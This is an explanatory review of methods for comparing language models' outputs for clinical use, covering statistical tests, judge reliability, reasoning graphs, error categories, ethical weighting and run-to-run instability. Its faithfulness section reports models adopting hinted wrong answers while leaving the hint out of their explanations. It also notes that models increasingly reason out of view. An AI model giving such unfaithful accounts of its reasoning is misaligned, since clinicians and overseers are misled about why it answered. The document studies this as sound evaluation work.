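Pope and colleagues test each description separately. Their method compares a model with a modified version of it, but it would work for any two models. Both models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. They split the prompts in each topic into one set for writing descriptions and another for testing them.

All answers to a given prompt go into the same set. In a clinical study, this would mean keeping all reasoning about one patient in one set. Otherwise, a description could pass the test because it matches details of a case that appears in both sets.

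GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ. A cheaper model then gets the description and one unseen response, without being told which model wrote it. It scores how well the response fits the description of the first model, from 0 to 100.

The researchers summarise these scores as an AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a random text from the first model scores higher than a random text from the second, with ties counting as half. Suppose four texts from Model A score 90, 70, 60 and 40, and four from Model B score 80, 50, 30 and 20. If each A text is paired with each B text, the A text scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 12/16 = 0.75. A useless description would have an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one an AUC of 1.

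A small sample can produce a high AUC by luck. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the scores, gives the probability (the p-value) of a result at least this high if the description were useless. For these eight texts it is about 17%, so the evidence is weak. For a single description and N texts, half from each model, the lowest AUC that reaches the usual 5% threshold is roughly:

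0.5 + 1.645 / √(3N)

This is about 0.61 for 80 texts and 0.55 for 400.

Testing many descriptions creates another problem. If 135 descriptions were all useless, about seven would still pass at the 5% threshold. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of the descriptions that pass, on average. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares each with its position in the list, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. Every description down to the last one that meets its threshold passes. With five invented descriptions, three pass:

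| Description | p-value | Threshold | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The fourth would have passed if it had been the only one.

The method found many differences between models that differed greatly. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on another model's reasoning traces, 108 of 135 descriptions passed on the personality prompts, with an average AUC of 0.74. The model trained to forget Harry Potter did show some differences when completing sentences from Wikipedia, where about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, but their average AUC was only 0.59.

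A description can pass the test and still be partly wrong, or be a weak guide to which model wrote a text. One description that passed combined narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional support for problematic statements, and the test can't show which of these helped tell the models apart. A clinical team would do better to test one claim at a time.

The number of descriptions that pass also depends on which model does the scoring. For a Llama 3 model in which the researchers had edited ten facts, an average of 29 descriptions passed with a Qwen model as scorer, 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano.

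To test whether the method finds known differences, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to answer as each of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a Buddhist. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other subjects. A judge decided whether each description matched. On a sample of 60, it agreed with two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time. This is a reasonable check of the matching, but not of the scores from 0 to 100.

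More subtle differences can be missed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method detected this assumption, because few of the 1,000 everyday prompts brought it out. A clinical team that wants to know how models handle pregnancy or drug allergies therefore needs enough cases that involve those conditions.

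One of these two methods used a language model to describe differences. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for features that were active more often for one model's texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had found that the autoencoder method revealed bigger differences than a language model did, at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found the two methods about equally accurate.

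The language model's descriptions were easier to use, however. It wrote that a new version of Gemini "uses tables", while the autoencoder method identified pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers confirmed this difference without a judge by using a program to count tables. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the old version's answers and 13.9% of the new version's. A clinical team could check some features the same way, such as how often a text mentions a drug by name.

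### A feature can identify a model and not matter

These tests don't measure whether a difference is important. Suppose two models write their reasoning for the same 200 held-out cases of infection, and 20 of the patients have a severe penicillin allergy on record. Model A nearly always starts with the patient's vital signs, while Model B starts with the main symptom, but both use the same facts. Model A recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, without mentioning the allergy in 8 of the 20 allergy cases, while Model B does so in none.

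| Feature | Model A | Model B | Accuracy in identifying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the vital signs | 196 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 97.5% |
| Recommends a penicillin despite an allergy | 8 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 52% |

The accuracy is the share of texts attributed correctly by a rule that assigns every text with the feature to Model A and every other text to Model B. For the vital signs, the rule correctly attributes 196 of A's texts and 194 of B's, or 390 out of 400. For the allergy, it correctly attributes 8 of A's texts and all 200 of B's, or 208 out of 400.

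A clinician would ignore the first feature but might refuse to use Model A because of the second. Ranking features by how well they identify the model would put these two in the wrong order.

LOT might not find the second feature. With the first feature alone, the classifier would misclassify only about 5% of new pairs, and the judge looks for more features only in those pairs. If the two habits are unrelated, about 4% of the misclassified pairs would include a missed allergy, so training would probably stop before the judge read one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if two models differ in several ways, LOT can stop after finding any set of features that separates them.

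Kempf and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting two numbers for each description:

frequency = (pairs to which the description applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which it points to the right model) / (pairs to which it applies)

The missed allergy has a frequency of 4% and an accuracy of 100%, which is close to one of their real results. A description of harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of pairs, but in those pairs it identified the model trained on risky financial advice with 100% accuracy. Keeping the two numbers separate stops a rare but perfectly consistent difference from looking like a weak one.

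The error rate also depends on which cases are counted. Model A missed the allergy in 4% of all cases but in 40% of the cases where the patient had one, which is far more alarming. Neither rate measures harm. If Model A had instead misspelled "amoxicillin" in 8 of the 200 cases and Model B never had, the frequency and accuracy would be the same as for the missed allergy, though the misspelling would be less harmful.

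Trivial features often identify real models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier only measures of length, layout, punctuation and repetition. It picked the right source among eight models 52% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Dunlap and colleagues compared two models on mathematics problems that both had solved, and traits such as headings and step-by-step detail identified the model 97% of the time. Codenames don't hide these features. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that two recent models could name the developer of 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

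Removing these clues helps only partly. When Modarres and colleagues had a model paraphrase every text and then stripped out the formatting and punctuation, a classifier using all their measures got 56% right, down from 81%. In clinical texts, paraphrasing could also change a dose or turn a firm recommendation into a tentative one. It seems safer to leave the texts unchanged and have the judge ignore style. In their prompt, Pope and colleagues ask for differences in content and meaning more than in style or formatting.

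Another option is to keep only the features that predict which answers people prefer. Dunlap and colleagues measure how well features predict preference because a trait such as frequent use of the letter "e" could distinguish two models even if nobody cares about it. But preference is a poor substitute for clinical importance, since a reader may well prefer a clear, friendly explanation that misses an allergy.

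Using another judge to stand in for human readers is riskier still. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of story scoring, the combined verdict of five judge configurations favoured the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Human readers favoured it only 55% of the time. All five configurations favoured the reasoning model, so agreement between judges is not evidence that people would see the same difference.

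Clinicians therefore need to review the features themselves, including the rare ones. They can read texts with and without each feature and decide whether it would change a patient's treatment, ideally before they know how well the feature identifies the model. In the invented example, they would also need to see the eight allergy cases. A random sample of 20 of Model A's texts would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

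## What clinical comparisons have found, and what written reasoning can show

Three studies from 2026 used language models to process other models' clinical answers. One turned diagnostic reasoning into graphs, one sorted wrong answers by type of error, and one compared the ethical values models discuss with the values their decisions favour. In all three, at least one of the models being compared also helped build or run the comparison.

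### Diagnostic reasoning as graphs

Experienced doctors are thought to approach similar cases in similar ways. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tested whether language models do too. Five models diagnosed 50 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine under three prompts, producing 750 reasoning texts. The baseline prompt asked directly for possible diagnoses with probabilities. An adversarial prompt had the model argue against its leading diagnosis before answering again, and a structured prompt had it summarise the problem, test each diagnosis, and defend or revise it.

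GPT-5.4 then turned each text into a graph of items (nodes) joined by labelled links (edges). The five types of node are clinical features, diagnoses, features that discriminate between diagnoses, references to evidence, and qualifiers, which are abstract descriptions such as "acute-onset". Three types of edge record that a feature supports a diagnosis, counts against it or discriminates between two diagnoses. The other four record that a finding made the model reconsider, and whether a diagnosis then became more likely, became less likely or stayed the same.

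In the earlier example of the woman with a suspected lung clot, the graph of Model C's reasoning would have a node for the clear X-ray, with "argues against" edges to pneumonia and heart failure. The real graphs averaged 47 nodes and 59 edges.

To compare two graphs, Patel combined five measures. Three of them use the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets of labels overlap:

J = (labels in both graphs) / (labels in either graph)

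If one graph lists a swollen calf, a fast pulse and a clear X-ray, and another lists a swollen calf, low oxygen and a clear X-ray, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The other two measures ignore the labels. One compares the frequency of each pattern, such as "feature supports diagnosis", and the other compares the share of edges that discriminate between diagnoses.

Patel sorted the cases into 20 clusters, first by organ system and then by text similarity. The same model's reasoning about two cases had an average similarity of 0.475 when the cases came from the same cluster and 0.472 when they came from different clusters. None of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

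Taken at face value, this means that a model's reasoning about two lung cases is no more alike than its reasoning about a lung case and a skin case. But the measure could hardly have shown anything else, as its parts make clear. These figures are for the structured prompt, with pairs drawn from all five models:

| Measure | Weight | Same cluster | Different clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patterns | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
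| Diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Clinical features | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Qualifiers | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Share of discriminating edges | 0.10 | 0.976 | 0.977 |

The overall similarity within clusters was 0.456 here, and about 0.40 of that came from the two measures that ignore labels. Nearly all the rest came from a rule that scored two graphs as identical on the qualifier measure when neither had a qualifier, which was true of about half of the pairs. Diagnoses and clinical features have 45% of the weight but added less than 0.002 to the overall score.

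Patel found this problem and recalculated the similarity from the labels alone. Cases in the same cluster then overlapped more than cases in different clusters (0.0021 versus 0.0006), and the difference was statistically significant in 7 of the 15 combinations. Both numbers are close to zero, partly because the prompt told GPT-5.4 to copy clinical features word for word, and two patients' records rarely use the same words. Matching features by meaning raised their overlap only from 0.002 to 0.003, though the threshold for a match was fairly strict.

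The clusters were also broad. All five lung cases were in one cluster, though two lung diseases can call for quite different reasoning. No doctors reasoned through the same cases, so nobody knows how similar experts' graphs would be. Patel therefore presents the result as a failure to detect stable patterns with this measure, not as proof that the models have none.

The graphs did register a difference that the prompt had asked for. Under the structured prompt, discriminating patterns were 33% more common.

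### How much the extractor contributes

Patel, a physician, checked 30 of GPT-5.4's graphs against the original texts. Of 1,783 edges, 98.4% were correct, and the graphs contained 94.8% of the reasoning relationships stated in the texts. These are good results, but they come from one reviewer, who also designed the scheme.

Claude Opus 4.7 then made new graphs from 20 of the same texts. Their average similarity to GPT-5.4's graphs was 0.593, which is easier to interpret next to the study's other reference points:

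| What was compared | Overall similarity | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| One text, GPT-5.4 twice | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| One text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Different cases in the same cluster | 0.456 | 0.002 |
| Graphs with shuffled labels | 0.466 | about 0.001 |

Patel points out that graphs differed more from case to case (similarity 0.456) than from extractor to extractor (0.593). This is a weak test, because two graphs of the same text should be more alike than graphs of two different patients. Similarity was 0.825 when the same extractor repeated the task and 0.466 when labels were shuffled, so changing the extractor removed about 65% of the similarity above the shuffled level.

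Changing the extractor lowered the similarity between graphs about two-thirds as much as changing the source model did, which matters to a team comparing source models. When two models reasoned about the same case, their graphs had a similarity of 0.488 if both were right and 0.484 if both were wrong. Changing the source model therefore lowered the similarity from 0.825 to about 0.49, a drop of 0.34, while changing the extractor lowered it by 0.23. These figures are rough because only 10 texts went through GPT-5.4 twice.

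The high score in the physician's check is consistent with this, because two extractors can each draw edges that the text supports and still choose different labels or divide the findings differently. If one extractor processes every text, the effects of these choices may largely cancel out when models are compared. They won't cancel out if the extractor handles some models' writing differently. A team can look for this by repeating the comparison with a second extractor.

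GPT-5.4 was itself one of the five source models. The other four were Gemini 3 Pro, the older GPT-5.2 and two Claude 4.5 models, Sonnet and Opus. The second extractor also came from the same family as two of the source models. Patel found that summary statistics for the graphs did not differ between source models. This makes a gross bias less likely, but GPT-5.4 may still have extracted its own reasoning more accurately than the other models'.

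### Wrong answers in four categories

In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 medical exam questions, 99.9% of them in Chinese. Three judges read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and assigned each answer to a category from a fixed set. The researchers recorded a category only if at least two judges chose it.

| Type of error | All models | Reasoning models | General models |
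|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap: the model lacks a medical fact | 38.2% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| Reasoning failure: it misapplies correct knowledge | 29.4% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Hallucination: it makes a plausible but false claim | 21.7% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| Instruction error: it misunderstands the question | 10.7% | 12.4% | 8.4% |

The shares in each column add up to 100%, so they leave out any error for which the three judges chose three different categories.

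Two co-authors with clinical backgrounds reviewed 100 of the errors, and their categories matched the judges' in 87. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. If the reviewers used the four categories about as often as the judges did, 87% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.82. Bi and colleagues still call the categories exploratory because the reviewers were not an independent panel and the overall agreement rate does not show how reliable each category is.

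The reliability of each category matters because two of them overlap. A model that doesn't know the right dose of a drug and confidently gives a wrong one has a knowledge gap and has also made a plausible false claim. Hallucinations made up 14.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 28.9% of the general models', a gap of 14.6 points. Combining the two categories gives 56.4% and 63.7%, a gap of 7.3 points. Up to half of the apparent difference in hallucination could therefore depend on how the judges divided errors between the two categories.

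The researchers also cut off every response at 2,048 tokens and marked it wrong if it had not yet reached an answer. This most affects models that write long reasoning. An unfinished response fits none of the four categories well, but the judges had no other category for it. The researchers did not count how many responses they cut off.

Two of the judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were also among the 172 source models. Bi and colleagues describe the third only as a comparable state-of-the-art model. Qwen3-235B scored 55.1% on the Chinese exams, so it judged errors on a kind of question that it often got wrong. A judge with the answer key can identify a wrong answer, but it may still need the relevant fact to tell whether the error came from a lack of knowledge or poor reasoning.

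The researchers use the categories mainly to contrast reasoning models with general ones, since a bias that affected both groups equally would not change the contrast. But they class both named judges as general models, so self-preference could affect one group more than the other. The rule that two judges must agree gives some protection against this.

### Values discussed and values chosen

Two models can discuss the same considerations and reach different decisions. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured both the considerations and the decisions. They gave 12 models 50 invented ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and collected ten answers from each model to each dilemma.

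The dilemmas involve four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). In one dilemma, holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will would promote beneficence and nonmaleficence but violate autonomy and justice.

The researchers removed sentences that only repeated the case from each answer, then had GPT-4.1-mini tag the remaining sentences with the principles they expressed. They analysed the visible answers, not hidden reasoning traces. For each answer, they calculated the fraction of each side's principles that it mentioned and averaged the two fractions. An answer about the psychiatric hold that mentioned every principle except justice would score (2/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. The average across models was 0.86, so the models usually discussed both sides.

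To measure what the models decided, GPT-4o-mini extracted the recommended action from each answer. A reviewer who checked 50 of these agreed with all of them. The researchers then estimated how strongly each principle influenced the decisions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the share of answers that chose the first action. Each d runs from −2 to 2 and records how much better the first action serves one principle than the second action does. It is 2 if the first action promotes the principle and the second violates it. The weights w₁ to w₄ are the ones that best fit the decisions across all 50 cases, and the researchers converted them to shares that add up to 100%:

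| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

A judge that grouped these answers by the principles they mention would probably put most of the models together, because models generally acknowledged the principles on both sides. But their decisions differ greatly. GPT-5.2's choices gave autonomy about a seventh of the weight that the physicians' choices did.

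The answers also made the decisions sound more open than they were. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Physicians were often divided on the same cases, and in 24 of the 50, neither action got more than 70% of their votes. An answer that weighs both sides carefully is therefore poor evidence that the model might have decided the other way.

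Chandak and colleagues also measured how much of each answer was about each principle, and got a lower average of 0.61. In the first version of the paper, they took this to mean that models write more about the principles that support their choice. But the score averages over both sides, so it cannot show which side got more attention.

The tags are another source of uncertainty. Two reviewers each accepted about 86% of GPT-4.1-mini's tags in a sample of 1,119 sentences, but neither looked for missing tags. Some of the mistakes they found, such as tagging a routine follow-up plan with a principle, would make the models seem to discuss more principles than they did. Even physicians often disagreed about which principles were at stake. When eight of them retagged the actions in the dilemmas without seeing the original tags, pairs agreed only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether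 an action affected a principle at all, and only 17% were about whether the action promoted or violated the principle.

GPT-5.2, one of the 12 source models, wrote the dilemmas and did the initial tagging of the actions. It did not judge the other models' answers, so it could not favour its own, but its tags could still affect every model's estimated weights. Physicians reviewed 110 of its dilemmas, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

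The first version of the paper is from May 2026 and the revised one from November:

| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians on the panel | 20 | 25 |
| Dilemmas in which neither action won over 70% | 21 | 24 |
| Physicians' weight on autonomy | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Models further from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians were | 3 | 4 |

The fourth model, Kimi K2, is barely past the cutoff. All four gave autonomy much less weight than the physicians did. The main findings held with the larger panel, which includes 17 of the original 20 physicians. The revised version also discloses that OpenAI partly funded the work.

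Such results can become outdated quickly. In a test added to the revised version, the researchers gave the dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2, in July 2026. The newer model's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. It gave autonomy a weight of 12%, twice GPT-5.2's, and its overall profile fell just inside the physicians' range.

### Whether the text shows what produced the answer

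Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A medically sound explanation can still be unfaithful, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that led to its answer. A judge that reads only the text cannot detect this.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The clearest result came from adding a hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B". Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% of the questions right. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%.

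ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The program the researchers used to find mentions could miss subtle ones, and they limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. The experiment is still convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it.

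Something similar could happen in a clinical comparison. Suppose a referral letter suggests gallstones, and a model adopts that diagnosis but cites only the patient's pain and blood tests as its reasons. A judge would group the explanation with others that reason from symptoms and test results, even though the model took the diagnosis from the letter.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the individual steps of each explanation by redacting them one at a time from the question and asking the model again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer, which suggests that the answers did not depend on most of the steps the models wrote.

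That figure probably understates how much the steps matter. If a fast pulse, a swollen calf and recent surgery all point to a clot, a model could use all three and still give the same answer when any one is missing. A step that states general medical knowledge may also have nothing in the question to redact.

The researchers also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and for Claude and Gemini the difference could be due to chance. Overall, removing steps slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models.

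Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on the six models whose cited concepts overlapped so little. When they removed each cited concept from the question, the answer changed 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They interpret this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

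Another of their results casts doubt on this reading. When they paraphrased the questions but kept all the clinical details, the answers changed about 22% of the time on average across the six models. Removing a concept that the model had called important changed the answers hardly more often than rewording the question did. Some of the changes counted as evidence of a concept's importance are probably just instability, and models tend to be less stable on questions they get wrong.

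*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* provides some contrary evidence. Scores for diagnosis and for written reasoning had a correlation of 0.85, and the researchers concluded that the models were not diagnosing by superficial pattern matching. But a model that chose its diagnosis first and then wrote the best case for it would produce the same correlation, because a good diagnosis is easier to justify well.

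*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in the field. The closest study it found, by Afolabi and colleagues, used only multiple-choice questions. Models may be more or less faithful when they write freely about a patient whose condition changes over time.

Long traces may not avoid the problem, even though the model writes them before it answers. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of unfinished reasoning in clinical models, distinguishes the diagnosis that a partial trace already states from the answer the model would give if its reasoning stopped there. A judge can find the stated diagnosis by reading the trace, but finding the answer the model would give requires running it again. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute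 reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Why the text still matters

Clinicians read and act on these explanations, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a doctor who accepts an explanation that mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack may give heparin. Afolabi and colleagues make a similar point about patients, who may believe a wrong answer because the reasons for it are persuasive.

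Comparing the texts is the right method for a hospital that wants to know what its doctors will read. The results need careful wording. Clinicians can check by reading whether Model C's explanations usually rule out other diagnoses, but their agreement about the text can't establish that the model reaches its diagnoses by ruling out others.

A team that wants to make the causal claim has to change the cases and see whether the answers change. If a model's explanations regularly cite penicillin allergies, the team can delete the allergy from some records and add one to others, then compare the prescriptions. It should also reword some records without changing their content, to measure how often the prescriptions change anyway. Chandak and colleagues did something close to this with three models. Rewording the parts of a dilemma that expressed values changed less than 9% of the decisions, while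 reversing those values, such as by making the patient prefer the opposite treatment, changed 23%. This is better evidence that the patient's wishes affect the decision than a mention of autonomy in the model's answer would be.

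## Whether a second run gives the same groups

A team that runs its judge only once cannot tell which groups would appear again in a second run. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight recent models the same 100 customer-support records up to ten times, asking each time for the main complaints, feature requests and reasons for giving feedback. When they compared two runs by the same model, an average of 62% to 88% of the themes had no match, depending on the model.

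The questions account for some of the difference between runs. All three asked for the top themes, so a theme that fell from fifth place to sixth counted as lost even if the model would have grouped the records the same way. But the study does measure grouping rather than scoring.

### What can change between runs

A team can test five sources of variation one at a time:

| What changes | How to test it alone |
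|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Repeat the run with everything else the same |
| Order of the texts | Shuffle the texts |
| Wording of the prompt | Reword the instructions without changing their meaning |
| Set of texts | Leave out a random fifth, and compare only the texts that both runs include |
| Version of the model | Rerun the saved texts and prompt after an update |

Chance affects every run, so the plain repeats serve as a baseline for the shuffled runs. If plain repeats score 0.80 on an agreement index and shuffled runs score 0.60, the order of the texts probably explains the extra disagreement. If both score 0.60, shuffling has added no measurable disagreement.

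Repeating a run with the inputs in the same order can miss a large effect of that order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small models chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. None changed a verdict when the answers were shown again in the same order, but reversing the order changed 19 to 47 of each model's 100 verdicts.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes consistency across prompt wordings the first test of a scoring judge, before any comparison with humans. For grouping, Bagal and colleagues compared three prompts on 1,000 records. The first gave only the task, the second told the model to work upwards from single records, and the third told it to use standard labels and fixed rules for ties. The third prompt produced the most stable themes, but about 80% of them still had no match in another run.

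A judge may group the same texts differently when the set of texts changes. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had a judge group written solutions to mathematics problems by approach, then group random subsets of the same solutions. The two groupings agreed on 89% of pairs of solutions when the judge read short summaries. Agreement fell to 79% when it read the full solutions, probably because the details obscured the main technique. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, also saw less stable output from longer interview segments, although they did not test this systematically.

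A company that hosts a model can update it without changing its name. Requesting a dated version is safer, but the company may withdraw that version. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform dropped the older one during the study. Ayyagari called the remaining judges by their general names and checked that the version reported by the server stayed the same. A clinical team could do the same, and also keep a fixed set of texts to regroup after each update. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a similar design for scoring, in which four successive releases of one model judge the same test sets.

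If a second judge scores the quality of the groups, its scores will vary as well. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a study of categories for software engineering, measures the two kinds of variation separately. When three judges each scored the same sets of categories five times, the gap between a judge's highest and lowest scores averaged 0.26 to 0.50 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

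### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a program picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same output.

On most hosted services it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why:

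1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers.
3. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher cannot control.

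When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares the tokens a small model chose when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The winning token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 4% of steps where the top two scores were closest. When the researchers ran each text alone twice, nothing changed. Rare changes add up over a long reply. Before the researchers trained the model to make near-ties rarer, 53.8% of its replies to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two conditions.

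When a judge groups texts, a changed token might alter only a group's name, or it might start a new group to which the judge adds later texts.

In scoring studies, language models still changed some verdicts between runs at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports rates of 2% to 9% for frontier judges, based on repeats at temperature zero and repeats with a random string added to the prompt.

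Ayyagari ran four language models as judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one set of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. On items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Gemini's list of the best models still stayed the same in all ten runs because the changes largely cancelled out. For two Claude Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Changes in grouping may cancel out less easily than changes in scoring, since one early decision can affect the categories for every later text.

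Software can avoid the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it then runs at roughly half the speed. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that run models on servers have begun to adopt such software. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can use it to make a run reproducible. The groups could still change with the order of the texts or the wording of the prompt, so the other tests are still necessary.

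### Comparing pairs of texts

Group names are a poor basis for comparing runs. A judge may call a group "ruling out alternatives" in one run and "diagnosis by exclusion" in the next, or give the same name to two different sets of texts. Bagal and colleagues matched names by their embeddings, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.82. At that cutoff, 55% of Claude Fable 5's themes had no match in a new set of runs on 100 records. For the same answers, the unmatched share was 36% at a cutoff of 0.76 and 81% at 0.90.

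Whether two texts are in the same group does not depend on the group's name. Suppose a judge sorts six texts twice:

- Run 1: {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}
- Run 2: {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}

Six texts make 15 pairs:

| | Together in run 2 | Apart in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Together in run 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Apart in run 1 | 3 | 6 |

The plain Rand index is the share of pairs that both runs treat the same way, here (4 + 6) / 15 = 0.67. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Run 1 puts 6 pairs together and run 2 puts 7 together, so chance alone would put 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs together in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

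ARI = (pairs together in both runs − number expected by chance) / (average number together in each run − number expected by chance)

For these runs, the score is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

The correction matters most when there are many small groups. Suppose a judge sorts 20 texts into ten groups of two, then into ten completely different groups of two. The plain Rand index is still 0.89, because both runs keep 170 of the 190 pairs apart, but the adjusted index is −0.06. The 89% and 79% that Petrov and colleagues report are plain Rand indexes, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the group sizes. The researchers note that a judge could look consistent by putting every solution in one group, and they read the groups to rule this out.

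*AgentGrad* (2026), a method for improving prompts, reports how well a language model's groupings agreed across five runs on the same written feedback. The index of agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.515 on one set of feedback and 0.412 on another. Both are well above chance, but a good number of texts could still change groups between runs. With 100 texts in two groups of 50, an index of 0.51 would mean that 14 texts had changed groups.

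Some of that movement may come from asking for too many groups. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) compared five runs of an ordinary clustering algorithm on GPT-2's vocabulary, and the adjusted index fell as the number of groups rose.

Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies that used language models to find themes in texts, and made recommendations for clinical transcripts. They advise rerunning the analysis with different random seeds or on bootstrap samples (random samples of the texts drawn with replacement), then comparing the runs using the adjusted Rand index or the variation of information. They use Cohen's kappa more narrowly, to detect vague category definitions.

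The variation of information measures how much uncertainty remains about a text's group in one run when its group in the other is known, summed over both directions. It is 0 for identical groupings and 1 bit for the two runs above. It is not corrected for chance, so the adjusted Rand index is easier to compare across studies.

### The pair table

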